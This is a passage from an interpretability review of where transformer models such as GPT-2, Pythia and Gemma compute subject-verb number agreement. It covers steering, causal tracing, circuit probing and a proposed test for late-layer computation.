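The direction was the first principal component of the head's outputs on English sentences, scaled to length 1. The strength α was chosen on a separate set of examples. Adding the direction on Spanish sentences with singular subjects made plural verbs more likely than singular ones, and subtracting it on sentences with plural subjects made singular verbs more likely. Most other predictions stayed the same. In one example, the ten most likely tokens before the change included "era", "es" and "fue", all singular forms of "to be". Afterwards they included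 the plural forms "son" and "eran".

A preference for English words such as "have" could not produce this result. The head's output must contain a number signal that works in both languages, and the model must turn it into Spanish verb forms afterwards. We would expect this from output-side processing. If the layers above 13 worked out the number again, they should have restored the right verb. They could have done so, because a head in layer 17, the last layer, reads number directly from the subject noun, which the intervention left unchanged.

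The test may not rule out a weaker form of late computation. If late neurons combine competing number signals, an artificially strong one might override the others. The pythia-1b experiment reduces this worry because Yao and colleagues reversed the preference by swapping in the head's natural output from the partner sentence. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction reversed the Spanish verb preference only for plural subjects. For singular subjects it only weakened the preference, possibly because another route or a default preference for singular verbs counteracted the change.

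It is also possible to avoid choosing a strength. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) steers text generation by reflecting the residual stream at the last token. With μ as the average stream and q as a direction of length 1 that carries number, the reflection is:

h′ = h − 2((h − μ) · q)q

The intervention moves a residual stream from the plural side of the average to the same distance on the singular side. The study covers six models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with prompts in which the attractor always has the opposite number to the subject. For each model, it takes the direction from the layer where intervening flips the verb most. This layer may be well above the one that first wrote the number signal, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers add.

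### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

When Niu and colleagues applied causal tracing to subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 XL, attention mattered most around layer 25 of 48, and MLPs mattered most in layers 30 to 35. Meng and colleagues had found the reverse order for factual recall, with MLPs acting before attention.

The depths for agreement fit poorly with the idea that the final layers work out the number, since twelve layers follow the MLP peak. They also don't fit well with the idea that output-side processing happens only in the last two layers. The model may start converting the number into a verb form in layers 30 to 35 and finish near the top, or the MLPs in those layers may strengthen the number signal, which later layers then convert.

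The noise can hide which noun the subject is, and the noun's meaning also affects how likely the verb is, so some of the measured effect may have nothing to do with agreement. Replacing "authors" with "author" instead of adding noise would isolate the effect of number.

In another experiment in the same paper, Niu and colleagues edited the weights of an MLP in GPT-2 XL so that the model would write "is" after "The authors near the taxi drivers". The edited model also wrote "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but it still wrote "are" after "The pilots near the dancers". The edit changed what the model associates with one noun and left the general conversion of plural subjects into plural verbs intact. These two parts of agreement can evidently be changed separately, although the experiment does not show where in the model the conversion happens.

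### Information that is present but not used

Many studies look for grammatical number by training a classifier on a layer's vectors. If the classifier succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but the model may not use it. For example, in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a small transformer to compute a² + b modulo 113. A linear classifier could read b² from the model's vectors with 100% accuracy, although the task never requires b², because anything that identifies b also identifies its square.

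Their own method, circuit probing, looks for the neurons that compute a quantity. It keeps the model's weights fixed and learns which neurons of a single attention or MLP block to switch off. The remaining neurons should give similar outputs within each group of subjects, singular or plural, and different outputs between the two groups. A penalty keeps the number of remaining neurons small. The researchers then remove these neurons from the intact model and test whether its behaviour changes. On the arithmetic task, circuit probing recovered b² with only 54.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

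In GPT-2 Small, a linear classifier could decode the subject's number from the early layers through the last. But removing the neurons that a search had identified in the attention block of layer 6 (the layers run from 0 to 11) did the most harm to the choice between "is" and "are". It also harmed that choice in sentences with two attractors, although the search had used sentences with only one. Removing equally many random neurons from the same block did no harm.

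Lepori and colleagues also searched for the neurons that detect a noun's own number. Using attractors, such as "parents" in "the farmer near the parents", they found these neurons in the MLP of layer 0. Removing them reduced subject-verb agreement accuracy almost to chance, so the same neurons seem to detect the subject's number too.

GPT-2 Small therefore appears to detect number in its first layer and move the subject's number to the prediction position about halfway through the network. Most of the verb neurons that Niu and colleagues list for this model are later, in layers 10 and 11. This gap is evidence that those neurons help write the verb rather than work out the number, though it does not explain why so few neurons in layers 7 to 9 are on the lists.

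The result was less clear in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. No single block was essential for subject-verb agreement, and removing parts of the attention blocks in layers 7 and 18 lowered accuracy only slightly. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several circuits may redundantly compute grammatical number. If so, the effect of removing one circuit would understate its normal role, and some of the selection could happen at layer 18, three-quarters of the way up the model.

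Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied the same problem in an artificial language. In a sequence such as "([{}])", each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, much as a verb must match its subject and not another noun. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer. A classifier could estimate how many brackets were open, with a correlation of 0.67. Yet removing the corresponding direction from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4 points.

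The unused information may have been useful earlier, because the classifiers read the output of the final block, after the attention step had finished. When Sharma and colleagues removed decoded directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine the attention weights, attention to the right bracket fell by between 78 and 89 percentage points. A direction that is essential in one layer can therefore remain in the next without being used. Likewise, being able to decode grammatical number from the last layers of a language model is weak evidence that those layers compute it.

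They also ran a pilot on subject-verb agreement, with up to three attractors and a special token where the verb belongs. Accuracy was above 99% for every number of attractors. In three of four models, blocking the second-layer attention link from the verb token to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth model used both layers and failed completely only when the researchers blocked the link in both.

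The pilot shows that the link between subject and verb is necessary. It does not show that the decoded number is unused, because Sharma and colleagues report no test in which they removed the number direction. These models select the subject mostly in their last layer, but this is weak evidence about depth because they have only two layers.

### The best case for late computation

The position of the transport heads in Pythia and Gemma indicates that the larger models, too, select the subject fairly late. Since selecting the subject is part of computing agreement, an important step of that computation takes place in the upper layers.

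Errors with attractors also suggest that the competition between nouns lasts through many layers. If a model settled the number long before its last layer, the noun next to the verb might have less influence. People make the same errors, and *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) recounts that speakers continuing "the key to the cabinets" often say "are". Readers also slow down less at a verb with the wrong number if an attractor matches it. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models struggle in constructions that are hard for people, and suggests that they may rely on specific patterns or surface cues instead of a general rule.

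Yao and colleagues report that during training, pythia-1b's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8% as its main transport head moved from the last layer to an earlier one, and that the remaining errors were on sentences with attractors. Perhaps attractors interfere less when the model selects the subject in the last layer.

MLPs in pythia-1b also add to the number signal as it passes through the network, so the late layers may receive an unfinished signal and complete it.

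### Why the case falls short

The neurons with high attribution scores are MLP neurons, which receive the subject's number from attention heads. Late selection therefore explains why these neurons respond late, but it does not show that they do the selecting. The readout neurons in pythia-1b apparently do not do the selecting, because an attractor by itself hardly activates them.

Attractor errors could also begin in the attention heads. If a head takes too much information from "cabinets" and too little from "key", it passes on a weak or wrong number signal, and even a perfect readout will then favour the wrong verb. The limited-memory model makes this plausible because its single attention head learned to track subjects and verbs without direct supervision, and the model reproduces interference of the kind seen in people.

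When a model gets the verb wrong, one could locate the failure by examining the transport head's output. If that output is already weak or reversed along the number direction, the error arose during selection. If it is normal, the error arose later. Yao and colleagues have identified both the number direction and the readout neurons in pythia-1b, so the test would need no new method.

The fall in accuracy during training is weak evidence for late selection. In pythia-1b, the fall is eight of 192 sentence pairs. The median accuracy of the ten pythia-410m models also fell, from 96.9% to 91.7%, although the average depth of their leading heads hardly changed. A shift of the selection to an earlier layer is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the fall.

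The MLPs that add number information can strengthen the signal without deciding which number it should carry. In pythia-1b, for example, the plural detectors at the subject do this without having to choose between nouns. MLPs above the head could still affect the decision if they could override the number that arrives, but in the swapping experiment on pythia-1b and the steering experiment on Gemma 2B, the verb followed the altered number.

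That is the strongest evidence for output-side processing, but it comes from models with one and two billion parameters. No one has run the same test on LLaMA-2 7B, whose agreement neurons are the most concentrated in the last layers. Researchers could swap the number signal at the prediction position just before layer 30, in sentences with attractors, and record both the verb and the activations of neurons 5279 and 566. If those neurons follow the swapped number, they are converting a number that earlier layers have already worked out into a verb form. If they return to the original subject's number, the last layers are helping to work out the number.
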